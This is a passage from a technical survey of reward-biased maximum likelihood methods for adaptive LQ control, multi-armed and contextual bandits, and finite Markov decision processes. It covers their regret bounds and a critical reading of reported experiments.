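In the example, every model with A − 0.30B = 0.70 fits the data equally well, and J* falls as B increases along this line. If B is known to be at most 2, the bias pushes the estimate past the true values to about A = 1.3 and B = 2, where J* is 1.36. The optimal gain for this model is −0.55, so the learner switches to that gain. The model predicts that 20% of each deviation will remain, but 45% actually does, which contradicts the estimate. The data from this second gain also give A − 0.55B = 0.45, which is enough to identify the system because the two equations have only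 one solution, A = B = 1.

In 1983, Kumar analyzed this method for LQ systems with a finite list of candidate matrices. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) recounts his proof that plain least squares can converge to a wrong candidate with positive probability, while the cost-biased controller attains the optimal average cost. Like the 1982 argument for Markov chains, the proof relied on the list being finite.

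Campi and Kumar got around this 15 years later, for matrices in any known compact set. Their proof compares the estimate with a substitute for the true model. It first treats the true matrices as random draws to show that, except for a set of true matrices of measure zero, least squares converges to the true values in every direction of parameter space in which information keeps accumulating. The substitute takes the least-squares values in those directions and the true values in all others. It therefore converges to the true model, and its squared error exceeds the minimum by only a bounded amount, so any α(t) that grows to infinity eventually eliminates every model with a J* clearly above the true one.

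Campi and Kumar require the weight α(t) to grow more slowly than log t, whereas for Markov chains Kumar and Becker required only that it grow more slowly than t. The stricter limit is meant to keep the system stable. The controller uses a clearly wrong gain in at most about α(t) of the first t steps, but the state may grow exponentially during those steps. If the state doubled in each such step, 100 in a row would multiply it by about 10³⁰, and a weight of √t would allow 100 such steps in the first 10,000. Campi and Kumar suspected that their condition was much stricter than necessary. They proved stability and an optimal long-run average cost, but no regret bound.

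### From a bias to a confidence set

A year earlier, *Achieving Optimality in Adaptive Control* (Campi, 1997) had proposed a more general principle called "Bet On the Best", which is to act on the model with the lowest optimal cost among those that the data have not ruled out. *Adaptive Control of Linear Time Invariant Systems* (Bittanti and Campi, 2006) formalized the principle and pointed out that it may succeed where more standard versions of the cost bias fail.

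Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári (2011) proved the first regret bound for LQ control in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*. They replaced the additive bias with an ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate that contains the true matrices with high probability. Their algorithm, OFULQ, picks the model with the lowest J* in this set and applies that model's optimal gain. In the example, the ellipsoid would be stretched along the line A − 0.30B = 0.70, so the optimistic choice again moves along that line. OFULQ computes a new gain only after the data have become substantially more informative, so the number of gain changes grows only like log T. Its regret grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors.

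The bound depended exponentially on the dimension of the system. Ibrahimi and colleagues reduced this dependence to a polynomial in 2012, according to *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2019). Abeille and Lazaric (2020) object in *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation* that the analysis also assumes the learner starts with a set of well-behaved models that includes the true model, and gives no way to find one.

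Shirani Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis (2020) treat optimism, "bet on the best" and the cost-biased approach as three names for one idea. The three do share a motive, but only the confidence set has an error probability.

### The bias as a penalty

Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, set the two methods side by side. OFULQ minimizes J*(θ) subject to $V_t(\theta)\le\gamma$. Dividing the cost-biased criterion by α(t) turns it into

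$$J^*(\theta) + \frac{1}{\alpha(t)}V_t(\theta),$$

which has the form of a penalty for violating that constraint. The factor 1/α(t) stands where a Lagrange multiplier would, although RBMLE, like MEX, fixes it in advance.

If $\hat\theta$ minimizes the combined criterion, it is also the optimistic choice from a confidence set, namely the set of models with $V_t(\theta)\le V_t(\hat\theta)$. Any model in this set fits at least as well as $\hat\theta$, so if it also had a lower J*, it would have a lower combined criterion, which is impossible. The converse can fail. Because J* is not convex, OFULQ may choose a model that does not minimize the combined criterion for any α.

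Mete and colleagues then use the penalty and the constraint together. Their augmented algorithm, ARBMLE, chooses

$$\theta_t \in \arg\min_{\theta\in\mathcal{S}\cap\mathcal{C}_t}\big\{V_t(\theta)+\alpha J^*(\theta)\big\},\qquad \alpha=\alpha_0\sqrt{T},$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the known set of possible models, $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the ellipsoid from 2011, and $V_t$ now includes a small regularization term. The weight is the same from the first step to the last, so the designer needs to know the horizon T in advance.

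Their proof splits the regret into four sums. Three concern random noise, changes of gain and errors in predicting the next state, and they follow the 2011 analysis almost unchanged. The fourth adds up J*(θ_t) − J*(θ°). For OFULQ this sum is at most zero as long as the ellipsoid contains the truth, but a penalized estimate may be less optimistic than the truth. Since θ_t minimizes the criterion,

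$$J^*(\theta_t)-J^*(\theta^\circ)\;\le\;\frac{V_t(\theta^\circ)-V_t(\theta_t)}{\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{\beta_T}{\alpha},$$

where β_T is the squared radius of the ellipsoid and grows only logarithmically. Over T steps the total is at most $\beta_T\sqrt{T}/\alpha_0$, and the whole regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

The step also shows why the weight has to be so large. With a weight below log T, as in Campi and Kumar's theorem, the same bound would be of order T or worse, so it would not guarantee sublinear regret. After a million steps, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000. The theorems about long-run averages and regret therefore cover different algorithms.

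### Simulations on aircraft and unstable systems

Mete and colleagues compared both versions of RBMLE with five other methods. Input perturbation adds shrinking random noise to the control, and randomized certainty equivalence adds noise to the estimate. Thompson sampling draws a model at random from a distribution around the least-squares estimate. StabL is OFULQ with extra noise at the start. The table below gives the regret after 500 steps, averaged over 50 runs.

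| Method | Unstable Laplacian | Large transient | Unmanned aerial vehicle | Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBMLE | 3,233 | 5,930 | 16,144 | 540,297 |
| ARBMLE | 3,233 | 5,930 | 16,135 | 528,805 |
| Input perturbation | 3,251 | 5,955 | 16,164 | 540,248 |
| Randomized certainty equivalence | 3,408 | 6,396 | 180,639 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| StabL | 1.8 × 10⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁷ |
| OFULQ | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 5.4 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹² | 4.9 × 10⁶ |
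| Thompson sampling | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 8.2 × 10¹¹ |

The first system has three weakly coupled states that slowly drift apart without control. In the second, a small disturbance grows as it passes from one state to the next. The state seems to have exploded in at least some runs, given the enormous figures at the bottom. Mete and colleagues also suspect this and attribute it to temporary instability.

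ARBMLE's regret is only slightly lower than input perturbation's, by 0.6%, 0.4%, 0.2% and 2.1% on the four systems, and plain RBMLE has slightly higher regret than input perturbation on the Boeing 747. On a further system, which a controller can stabilize but not fully control, input perturbation has the lowest regret of the three, at 15,628 against 15,663 for ARBMLE and 15,665 for RBMLE. The tables give no error ranges, so most of these differences may be due to chance.

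I doubt that the experiment shows much about the effect of the bias. Every run began with 50 steps under a controller already known to stabilize the system, with random noise added to the control, which makes it possible to estimate A and B separately. The bias was also small. With α₀ = 0.01 and T = 500, its weight is 0.22, so in the one-dimensional example the gap of 0.52 between the two models' J* would change the criterion by 0.12, while a single step of noise adds about 1 to the squared error. A comparison with plain least squares (α = 0) after the same 50 steps would settle the matter, but Mete and colleagues did not include one.

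The simulations do support the claim that a little optimism works better than a lot over 500 steps. OFULQ's estimate lies on the edge of the confidence ellipsoid, whereas RBMLE's usually lies well inside it, near the least-squares estimate. *The Reward Biased Method*, a later overview by Mete, Singh and Kumar, plots the estimation errors for one linear system and finds that RBMLE's are smaller. It suggests that the confidence-set method might do better with less optimism.

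The good results of input perturbation also agree with theory. A little independent noise in the control breaks the fixed proportion between control and state, and Abeille and Lazaric cite several proofs that certainty equivalence with such noise already achieves regret of order √T, the best possible rate. Optimism can therefore improve only the constants in LQ control. Abeille and Lazaric argue that it does, because random noise explores all directions equally, including those that hardly affect the cost. The regret bound for the best perturbation method grows with the 5.5th power of the norm of P, which measures the cost of controlling the system. The bound for their own optimistic algorithm grows with the square of that norm times another cost factor to the power 1.5. However, the perturbation method has the better dependence on dimension when there are far fewer controls than states.

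### The missing proof for plain RBMLE

RBMLE and ARBMLE produced the same estimates in most of the simulations, so the ellipsoid made no difference there, but the proof depends on it. Without the ellipsoid constraint, the criterion guarantees only that the squared error of θ_t is within β_T + αJ*(θ°) of the minimum. This margin is of order √T instead of log T, and the bound on the size of the state, which Mete and colleagues take from the 2011 analysis, grows with the margin. The bound would then allow the state to grow like a power of T, and the rest of the proof would fail.

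Mete and colleagues left a regret bound for plain RBMLE as an open problem in 2022, and their later overview still lists it as one. No proof for LQ control appears to have followed. *Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (2023) has the closest result, proving regret of order √T log T with α(t) = √t for Markov decision processes with discounted rewards and transition probabilities that are linear in the unknown parameter. That setting does not include the unbounded states and quadratic costs of a linear system. In other work on LQ control, *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) obtains √T regret while meeting probabilistic safety constraints at every step.

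### Searching for the minimum

All of these guarantees for optimistic estimates assume that the controller can find the model it is supposed to choose. The squared error is a convex function of A and B, but J* is not. In the one-dimensional system, B = 1 and B = −1 have the same optimal cost of 1.62, since the controller only has to reverse the sign of its input. At B = 0 the control has no effect and the cost is infinite, whereas a convex function is never higher at the midpoint than at both ends. When the data leave the sign of B in doubt, the combined criterion can have a local minimum on each side of zero, and a descent method that takes small steps will not cross from one to the other.

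The usual method is projected gradient descent. In *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*, Abbasi-Yadkori (2012) differentiates the Riccati equation to get the gradient of J*, takes a step downhill, and projects the result back onto the ellipsoid. Mete and colleagues used the same approach for RBMLE, ARBMLE, OFULQ and StabL. It is not guaranteed to reach the global minimum, so the theorem for ARBMLE does not strictly cover the program that produced the table. The search does not have to be exact, though, because missing the minimum of the criterion by ε increases the bound on J*(θ_t) − J*(θ°) by only ε/α. With α of order √T, a constant error adds at most order √T in total.

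Researchers have found ways around the problem for the confidence-set version. *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators* replaces it with a convex program. Abeille and Lazaric instead add a fictitious second control that represents the choice of model, and require it to stay within the confidence set on average rather than at every step. They prove that this relaxed problem has an exact Lagrangian form, and find the multiplier by bisection. Reaching accuracy ε requires solving on the order of log(1/ε) Riccati equations, and the regret remains of order √T. Their penalty applies to the fictitious control, whose behavior need not match any single pair of matrices A and B, so the method does not compute the cost-biased estimate. As with Markov chains, Mete and colleagues know of no efficient search for that estimate.

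## Reward-biased index rules for bandits

For multi-armed bandits, the reward-biased estimate has an exact formula, so the learner does not have to search for it. If the N arms have unknown average rewards θ₁, …, θ_N, the optimal value J* is the largest of these averages.

An index rule computes a score for each arm from that arm's own record and the round number, then pulls the arm with the highest score. The UCB algorithm is an index rule. Becker and Kumar showed in 1981 that reward-biased estimation is one too when every arm pays either 0 or 1. This takes some explaining, because the reward-biased estimate comes from a single maximization over all the arms together. Write ℓ for the log-likelihood. The explanation is that two maximizations can change places:

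$$\max_\theta\Big\{\ell(\theta)+\alpha\max_i\theta_i\Big\}=\max_i\,\max_\theta\big\{\ell(\theta)+\alpha\,\theta_i\big\}.$$

On the right-hand side, the bonus goes to one arm at a time. A bonus for arm i changes only that arm's estimate and leaves the others at their observed averages. So the amount by which the bonus raises the maximum depends only on arm i's own record, and that amount is the arm's index.

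Liu and colleagues, in their 2020 bandit paper, extended this to a broad class of reward distributions that includes the Gaussian, exponential and Poisson. The 1982 method allows any increasing function of J* in the bias, and they chose the one that makes the algebra simplest. For an arm that pays 0 or 1, it is the log-odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)). If the arm has paid S times in n pulls, the biased log-likelihood is

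$$S\log\theta+(n-S)\log(1-\theta)+\alpha\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=(S+\alpha)\log\theta+(n-S-\alpha)\log(1-\theta).$$

This is the ordinary log-likelihood of the record with α of the failures changed to successes. With p = S/n, the biased estimate is p̃ = p + α/n, and the index is n[H(p) − H(p̃)], where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin flip with success probability p.

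Suppose one arm has succeeded in 60 of 100 pulls and another in 5 of 10. With α = 2 their indices are 0.89 and 0.82, so the learner pulls the first arm. With α = 3 they are 1.41 and 1.93, so it pulls the second. Counting three failures as successes raises the first arm's estimated success rate only from 0.6 to 0.63, but raises the second's from 0.5 to 0.8.

When α exceeds an arm's number of failures, the biased likelihood grows without limit as θ approaches 1, so the learner should pull that arm at once. Liu and colleagues instead cap p̃ at 1, which makes the index nH(p). An arm with a single pull then gets an index of zero, lower than that of a well-tested arm that yields a reward 60% of the time. An implementer should treat the index as infinite whenever α exceeds the number of failures.

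### The Gaussian index

Now let the rewards have a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². For an arm with average reward p after n pulls, the log-likelihood is −n(θ − p)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, and the bias that Liu and colleagues use is αθ/σ². The learner therefore maximizes

$$-\frac{n(\theta-p)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{\alpha\theta}{\sigma^2}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = p + α/n. Substituting this back gives

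$$\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\Big(p+\frac{\alpha}{n}\Big)-\frac{\alpha^2}{2n\sigma^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2}\Big(p+\frac{\alpha}{2n}\Big).$$

The factor α/σ² is the same for every arm, so the learner can drop it:

$$I_{\text{RBMLE}}=p+\frac{\alpha(t)}{2n},\qquad I_{\text{UCB}}=p+\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n}}.$$

The estimate rises by α/n, but the worse fit cancels half of that gain, so the index includes only α/(2n). Liu and colleagues use the common version of the UCB index for comparison.

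Suppose one arm has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls, another has averaged 0.5 over 10 pulls, and α = 5. The reward-biased indices are 0.6 + 5/200 = 0.625 and 0.5 + 5/20 = 0.75, so the learner pulls the second arm. If that arm keeps averaging 0.5, its index falls to 0.625 once it has been pulled 20 times in total, which ties the first arm. Under the UCB formula with t held at 110, the indices start at 0.91 and 1.47, and the second arm's index stays higher until that arm has been pulled about 57 times in total.

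The difference comes from how quickly the two bonuses shrink. The typical error in an average of n rewards is σ/√n. The UCB bonus shrinks at the same rate, so it stays a constant multiple of that error, apart from the slow growth of log t. The reward-biased bonus shrinks like 1/n, so it exceeds the typical error for a rarely pulled arm but eventually falls below it. With σ = 1, the average of the first arm above has a standard error of 0.1, while its reward-biased bonus is 0.025 and its UCB bonus is 0.31. A learner using the reward-biased index therefore stops pulling an arm sooner, which saves pulls if the arm really is worse but can lose a lot of reward if the arm was only unlucky.

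### Logarithmic regret and the unknown gap

The 1982 conditions leave the growth rate of α(t) largely open, and Liu and colleagues worked out how fast it should grow to keep regret small. Let Δ_a be the difference in average reward between the best arm and arm a, and let Δ be the smallest of these differences, the gap between the two best arms. For Gaussian rewards with variance at most σ², they proved that α(t) = C log t with C ≥ 256σ²/Δ gives

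$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\sum_{a\neq\text{best}}\Delta_a\Big[\frac{2C}{\Delta_a}\log T+\frac{2\pi^2}{3}\Big].$$

The same proof covers any rewards whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian, and Liu and colleagues prove similar theorems for other families. The regret bound grows as log T, as does Lai and Robbins's lower bound, which for Gaussian arms is 2σ² log T/Δ_a for each inferior arm. With two arms, the smallest permitted C gives an upper bound of 512σ² log T/Δ, 256 times the lower bound.

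The proof shows where the condition on C comes from. With high probability, every average lies within √(8σ² log t/n) of the true value. In the worst case, the index of the best arm therefore differs from its true average by

$$-\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2\log t}{n}}+\frac{\alpha(t)}{2n}\;\ge\;-\frac{4\sigma^2\log t}{\alpha(t)},$$

where the right-hand side is the minimum over all n. With α(t) = C log t, the index of the best arm can be too low by as much as 4σ²/C, however long the learner has been playing. This shortfall has to be smaller than the gap. Otherwise a well-tested second-best arm can keep a higher index than the best arm.

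The main objection to the theorem is that the learner needs to know the gap Δ to choose C, but someone who knew the gap would already know a good deal about the arms. Liu and colleagues answer that other algorithms, including UCB, have a similar dependence on the gap. UCB's regret bound also gets worse as the gap shrinks, but its index does not contain Δ, so a learner can run UCB without knowing the gap.

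The constant 256 is much larger than the proof needs. After 2α(t)/Δ_a pulls, an inferior arm's bonus is at most Δ_a/4, and the proof works for any C above 16σ²/Δ. The dependence on 1/Δ is harder to remove, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the best arm's first n pulls average Δ below the true mean of the second-best arm. The probability of this is about $e^{-2n\Delta^2/\sigma^2}$. The learner returns to the best arm only when C log t/(2n) exceeds Δ, which happens at about $t=e^{2n\Delta/C}$. If C is below σ²/Δ, this delay grows faster with n than its probability shrinks, and the expected regret grows like a power of T. Under UCB with σ = 1, the same initial pulls cause a delay of only about $e^{n\Delta^2/2}$, which grows more slowly than its probability shrinks for every gap.

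The constant required by the theorem makes the regret bound uninformative until very late. With two arms, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.1, C must be at least 2,560, and the bound is about 5,120 log T. Pulling the wrong arm in every round would lose 0.1T, which is less than the bound until about round 690,000.

### Estimating the gap during play

Liu and colleagues also give a version that learns the gap as it goes. In every round it computes an upper limit U_i and a lower limit L_i for each arm's true average,

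$$p_i\pm\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(N+2)\log t}{n_i}}.$$

If the lower limit of one arm is above the upper limits of all the others, the difference between that lower limit and the highest of those upper limits is a cautious estimate $\hat\Delta$ of the gap. If no arm stands out, the estimate is zero. The weight is then

$$\alpha(t)=\min\Big\{\frac{256\sigma^2}{\hat\Delta},\;\beta(t)\Big\}\log t,$$

where β(t) is any increasing function that grows without bound. Early in the game $\hat\Delta$ is zero and β(t) sets the weight. Once β(t) has grown large enough to force sufficient exploration, $\hat\Delta$ becomes accurate and the first term stops the weight from growing further.

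This keeps the order log T, at a considerable cost. When the learner knows the gap, the bound on the number of pulls of arm a is about 512σ² log T/(ΔΔ_a). In the adaptive version it is

$$\max\Big\{\frac{1024\,\sigma^2(N+2)}{\Delta^2}\log T,\;T_0\Big\},\qquad T_0=\min\Big\{t:\beta(t)\ge\frac{256\,\sigma^2(N+2)}{\Delta}\Big\},$$

plus a constant. With ten arms, the first term is 24 times as large as before for the second-best arm, and 240 times as large for an arm whose gap is ten times wider. The proof also uses a cap on the weight that is N + 2 times as large as the one in the printed algorithm, so a careful implementation should include that factor.

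The waiting time T₀ is a bigger problem. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used β(t) = √(log t), which grows extremely slowly. With ten arms, σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01, β(t) has to reach 307,200, so T₀ has about 41 billion digits. A faster-growing β such as √t would reduce T₀ to about 94 billion rounds. The adaptive version also needs upper and lower confidence limits for every arm, though one attraction of reward biasing was avoiding them.

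### Ten arms and a gap of 0.01

The experiments are much more favorable to the method than the bounds are. Liu and colleagues ran 100 trials of 100,000 rounds with ten arms and a gap of 0.01. In the first problem, the arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities from 0.61 to 0.70. In the second, the rewards are Gaussian with unit variance and averages between 0.41 and 0.67. The competitors included UCB, Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling (IDS), which weighs the expected loss from a pull against how much it would reveal about which arm is best. For the Gaussian arms, they used an approximate form of IDS based on variances. They measured computing times in separate runs of 10,000 rounds.

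| | RBMLE | IDS | Thompson sampling | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-or-1 rewards: mean regret | 264 | 406 | 427 | 1,810 |
| median | 191 | 184 | 404 | 1,816 |
| 95th percentile | 993 | 1,248 | 648 | 1,997 |
| Gaussian rewards: mean regret | 731 | 775 | 933 | 1,412 |
| median | 263 | 544 | 876 | 1,396 |
| 95th percentile | 2,158 | 1,862 | 1,473 | 1,725 |
| Milliseconds per decision, 10 arms (0-or-1) | 0.14 | 17.5 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
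| Milliseconds per decision, 70 arms (0-or-1) | 0.76 | 666 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

RBMLE had the lowest mean regret here and in all seven other problems Liu and colleagues tried, some with exponentially distributed rewards and some with a gap of 0.005. IDS was usually the closest competitor, but it took more than a hundred times as long per decision. (The table of computing times has the same entry for Thompson sampling at 30, 50 and 70 arms, so the figure for 70 may be a copying error.) In the Gaussian problem, RBMLE's lead over IDS could easily be due to chance, since the standard errors of the two means are about 83 and 68. Plain UCB is also a weak baseline. With 0-or-1 rewards, a UCB variant that adjusts for variance had a mean regret of 475, and one that uses the total number of rounds had 465.

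The Gaussian percentiles suggest that RBMLE fails by sometimes settling on the wrong arm. The second-best arm is 0.01 worse than the best and the third-best 0.02 worse, so playing one of them for the whole game would give a regret of 1,000 or 2,000. RBMLE's regret was 135 at the 10th percentile, 1,141 at the 75th and 2,108 at the 90th, as one would expect if exploration added about 135 and the learner then settled on the second- or third-best arm in the bad runs. Thompson sampling's regret was rarely as low as 135, but its 90th percentile was 1,305.

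The weight α(t) explains both results. In the Gaussian problem, the term with $\hat\Delta$ could limit α(t) only if the estimated gap exceeded 75, which is impossible with averages below 1. The learner therefore used α(t) = (log t)^1.5 throughout, which reaches 39 at the end. Once the best arm has had many pulls, an arm with gap Δ_a stays competitive for about α/(2Δ_a) pulls. Each pull adds Δ_a to the regret, so the arm adds about α/2 in total, whatever its gap. For nine inferior arms that is roughly 176, close to the regret in the good runs. But an arm that is 0.01 behind gets only about 2,000 pulls, and the standard error of its average is then 0.022, more than twice the gap, so the learner often stops comparing the two best arms before it can tell them apart.

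The experiments used a weight of C log t with C at most 3.4, whereas the theorem requires 25,600 and even the rough threshold of σ²/Δ is 100. So the low regret in the table comes from a weight with no useful guarantee at this horizon, and over a much longer game the bad runs would dominate the average.

### Arms with features

In many applications the arms have something in common. A news site that picks an article for each visitor can describe every combination of visitor and article by a list of features, and a click on one article then provides information about similar ones. In a linear contextual bandit, arm a has a feature vector $x_{t,a}$ with d entries in round t, and its expected reward is $\theta^\top x_{t,a}$ for an unknown vector θ. Hung and colleagues call their version of the method LinRBMLE. It computes

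$$\bar\theta_t=\arg\max_\theta\Big\{-\tfrac12\sum_{s<t}(\theta^\top x_s-r_s)^2+\alpha(t)\max_a\theta^\top x_{t,a}-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2\Big\},$$

where $x_s$ is the feature vector of the arm pulled in round s and $r_s$ is the reward. Two things have changed from the original method. The value term is now the best reward available in the current round, because the features change from round to round. And the sum of squares is a Gaussian log-likelihood that Hung and colleagues use whatever the true distribution of the rewards is. Their guarantee needs only noise with tails no heavier than Gaussian. The last term, with λ > 0, keeps the estimate well defined when there are few data.

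Exchanging the two maximizations again gives an index:

$$\hat\theta_t^\top x_{t,a}+\tfrac12\,\alpha(t)\,x_{t,a}^\top V_t^{-1}x_{t,a},\qquad V_t=\lambda I+\sum_{s<t}x_sx_s^\top.$$

Here $\hat\theta_t$ is the regularized least-squares estimate, and $w^2=x^\top V_t^{-1}x$ is larger when the past data contain less information about the direction x. If every arm has its own feature, w² is 1/(n + λ), and the formula matches the Gaussian index except for the λ. LinUCB, the standard algorithm for this problem, adds a multiple of w instead of w², so the two bonuses differ in the same way as √(2 log t/n) and α/(2n).

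With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of LinRBMLE satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le G_0^2\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{1}{2\alpha(t)}+\sqrt T\,G_0G_1+\tfrac12\,\alpha(T)\,G_1^2,$$

where G₀ and G₁ both grow like √(d log T). The first term is the shortfall from the Gaussian proof again. The estimated reward of the best arm may be too low by G₀w, the bonus makes up ½αw², and the difference is never more than G₀²/(2α). The last term is the cost of exploring. A constant α makes the first term grow like T, and α(t) = t does the same to the last. With α(t) = √t both are of order √T log T, and so is the whole regret.

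This bound does not depend on the gap. With α(t) = C log t, the shortfall settles at a constant that the gap has to exceed, but with α(t) = √t it shrinks to zero and eventually falls below any gap. The second choice also makes the learner explore more, so the regret guarantee is of order √T log T instead of log T. Thompson sampling has a somewhat weaker guarantee in this setting, and LinUCB's is of the same order as LinRBMLE's.

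Hung and colleagues also study generalized linear bandits, in which the expected reward is an increasing function μ of $\theta^\top x$, such as a logistic curve for rewards of 0 or 1. They replace the sum of squares with the log-likelihood of a matching distribution. The index then has no closed form, so the learner has to solve an equation for each arm. The proof also requires multiplying the value term by a slowly growing factor, such as 1 + log t, when the learner compares the arms. The regret is still of order √T log T.

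The main experiment had ten arms with three features each, 30,000 rounds and 50 trials. Hung and colleagues set α(t) = √t without tuning it.

| Final regret | LinRBMLE | LinUCB | Thompson sampling | IDS (variance-based) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 186 | 541 | 1,343 | 1,220 |
| Median | 179 | 15 | 1,358 | 45 |
| 95th percentile | 275 | 3,047 | 1,678 | 940 |

This is the reverse of the Gaussian experiment with separate arms. LinRBMLE has a higher median than LinUCB and IDS but hardly any bad runs, and its standard deviation is 42, against 1,487 for LinUCB. Hung and colleagues attribute this consistency to the extra exploration that the squared width encourages. The size of the weight probably matters as much. At the end of the game √t is 173, while (log t)^1.5 would be 33. LinUCB's bad runs may come from too little exploration, since it ran with a multiplier of 1 on its bonus and its usual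 guarantee would require about 7 here. A tuned variant of UCB without a regret guarantee did better than LinRBMLE, with a mean of 90.

LinRBMLE remains fast as the problem grows. With 200 arms and 300 features, it takes 4.5 milliseconds per decision, compared with 5.0 for LinUCB and 287 for the variance-based IDS.

### Rewards from a neural network

A linear model will fail if the reward depends on the features in a more complicated way. Hung and Hsieh replace $\theta^\top x$ with the output f(x; θ) of a neural network, so that θ now stands for all the network's weights. They make no assumption about the shape of the true reward function except that its values lie between 0 and 1. The likelihood is again a stand-in:

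$$\sum_{s<t}\big[r_sf(x_s;\theta)-b(f(x_s;\theta))\big]+\alpha(t)\max_af(x_{t,a};\theta)-\frac{m\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2.$$

The function b determines the distribution, and b(z) = z²/2 gives the Gaussian. The last term keeps the weights near their random starting point θ₀, and m is the width of the network.

Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a neural network, so Hung and Hsieh offer two approximations. NeuralRBMLE-GA (gradient ascent) trains a separate copy of the network for each arm, with the bonus on that arm's predicted reward, and compares the resulting values of the criterion. NeuralRBMLE-PC (parameter correction) trains one network without any bonus. It then uses an approximate formula to shift the weights for each arm as the bonus would have, and pulls the arm with the highest predicted reward.

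Both algorithms have a regret bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the effective dimension of the problem. The proof relies on the fact that a very wide network is nearly linear in its weights close to their starting point θ₀, so the argument for linear bandits still applies. This puts a new limit on α(t), which has to be large enough for exploration but not so large that it pulls the network's weights too far from θ₀ for the linear approximation to hold. With α(t) of order √t, both conditions hold if the network is wide enough. For the first algorithm, the required width grows at least like T¹⁶, which is about 10⁶⁷ for 15,000 rounds, while the networks in the experiments had a width of 100. Hung and Hsieh acknowledge that the theory needs very wide layers and note that the method works well with small ones.

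They tested it on six classification datasets. In each round the learner sees an example, picks a class, and receives 1 if the class is right and 0 otherwise, so regret is the number of mistakes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the averages over ten runs of 15,000 rounds were as follows.

| Method | Mistakes on MNIST | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralRBMLE-GA | 1,558 | 30 |
| NeuralUCB | 2,080 | 86 |
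| NeuralRBMLE-PC | 2,198 | 82 |
| Neural Thompson sampling | 2,586 | 180 |
| LinRBMLE | 11,852 | 279 |

The gradient version made the fewest mistakes on five of the six datasets and came within 0.1% of LinRBMLE, the best method, on the sixth. The correction version did worse than NeuralUCB on five of the six. All the rewards are 0 or 1, so the Bernoulli likelihood is the natural choice, but surprisingly, the Gaussian likelihood and a mixture of the two gave lower regret.

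The gradient version also avoids a large matrix inversion that NeuralUCB and neural Thompson sampling use to measure uncertainty. On one dataset with 378 features, it took 1.7 seconds per round, while NeuralUCB took 9.9, including 9.7 for the inversion. However, in the regret experiments, Hung and Hsieh sped up NeuralUCB, neural Thompson sampling and their own correction version by using only the diagonal of that matrix. The timings and regret results therefore come from different versions of these algorithms, and the cruder measure of uncertainty may account for some of the gradient version's lead.

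## Value-biased model fitting in reinforcement learning

In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, an action affects the next state as well as the current reward, so a learner may have to take several unrewarding steps in a row to find out whether they lead to a reward. Kumar and Becker designed their method for such problems, but no one proved a regret bound for it until 2020, when Mete and colleagues did so for a version that handles MDPs with finitely many states and actions.

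### Logarithmic regret in finite MDPs

Let S be the number of states and U the number of actions. The learner knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and knows which transitions are impossible. All it knows about the other transitions is that none has a probability below some $p_{\min}$. The algorithm works in episodes of 2, 4, 8 and so on steps. At time $\tau_k$, when episode k begins, it computes

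$$\theta_k\in\arg\max_\theta\Big\{\alpha(\tau_k)\,J^*(\theta)-\sum_{x,u}n_k(x,u)\,\text{KL}\big(\hat p_k(x,u)\,\|\,\theta(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $n_k(x,u)$ counts how often the learner has taken action u in state x, and $\hat p_k$ holds the observed transition frequencies. The sum is the amount by which the negative log-likelihood of θ exceeds that of the MLE. The learner then follows the optimal policy for $\theta_k$ until the episode ends. Episodes are long, with only 19 in a million steps. This limits the reward lost by switching policies, since a new policy may start in a state that is bad for it.

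As with bandits, the two maximizations can change places, which gives every policy an index:

$$I_k(\pi)=\max_\theta\Big\{\alpha(\tau_k)\,J(\theta,\pi)-\sum_{x,u}n_k(x,u)\,\text{KL}\big(\hat p_k(x,u)\,\|\,\theta(x,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

This maximization changes only the transition probabilities for the actions that π takes and leaves the rest at their observed frequencies. Policies that agree in most states therefore share most of their data. An MDP with 20 states and 20 actions has about 10²⁶ deterministic policies, so the index is useful for the proof but not for computation.

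The proof resembles the one for Gaussian bandits. The weight is $\alpha(t)=a\log(t^bS^2U)$ with b > 2. With high probability, the index of the best policy, divided by α(t), falls short of that policy's true average reward by at most $S^3U/(2a\,p_{\min})$. This shortfall has to be smaller than Δ, the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best policies, so the theorem requires

$$a>\frac{S^3U}{2\,p_{\min}\Delta}.$$

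The smallest transition probability matters because a small error in the frequency of a rare event can cost a lot of likelihood. Once the learner has tried all the actions of an inferior policy often enough, that policy's index stays below the best one. The number of trials this takes is proportional to α(T), so the regret grows like log T. If a is a fixed multiple of its minimum, the leading term of the bound is proportional to

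$$\frac{S^8U^2}{p_{\min}\Delta^3}\log T.$$

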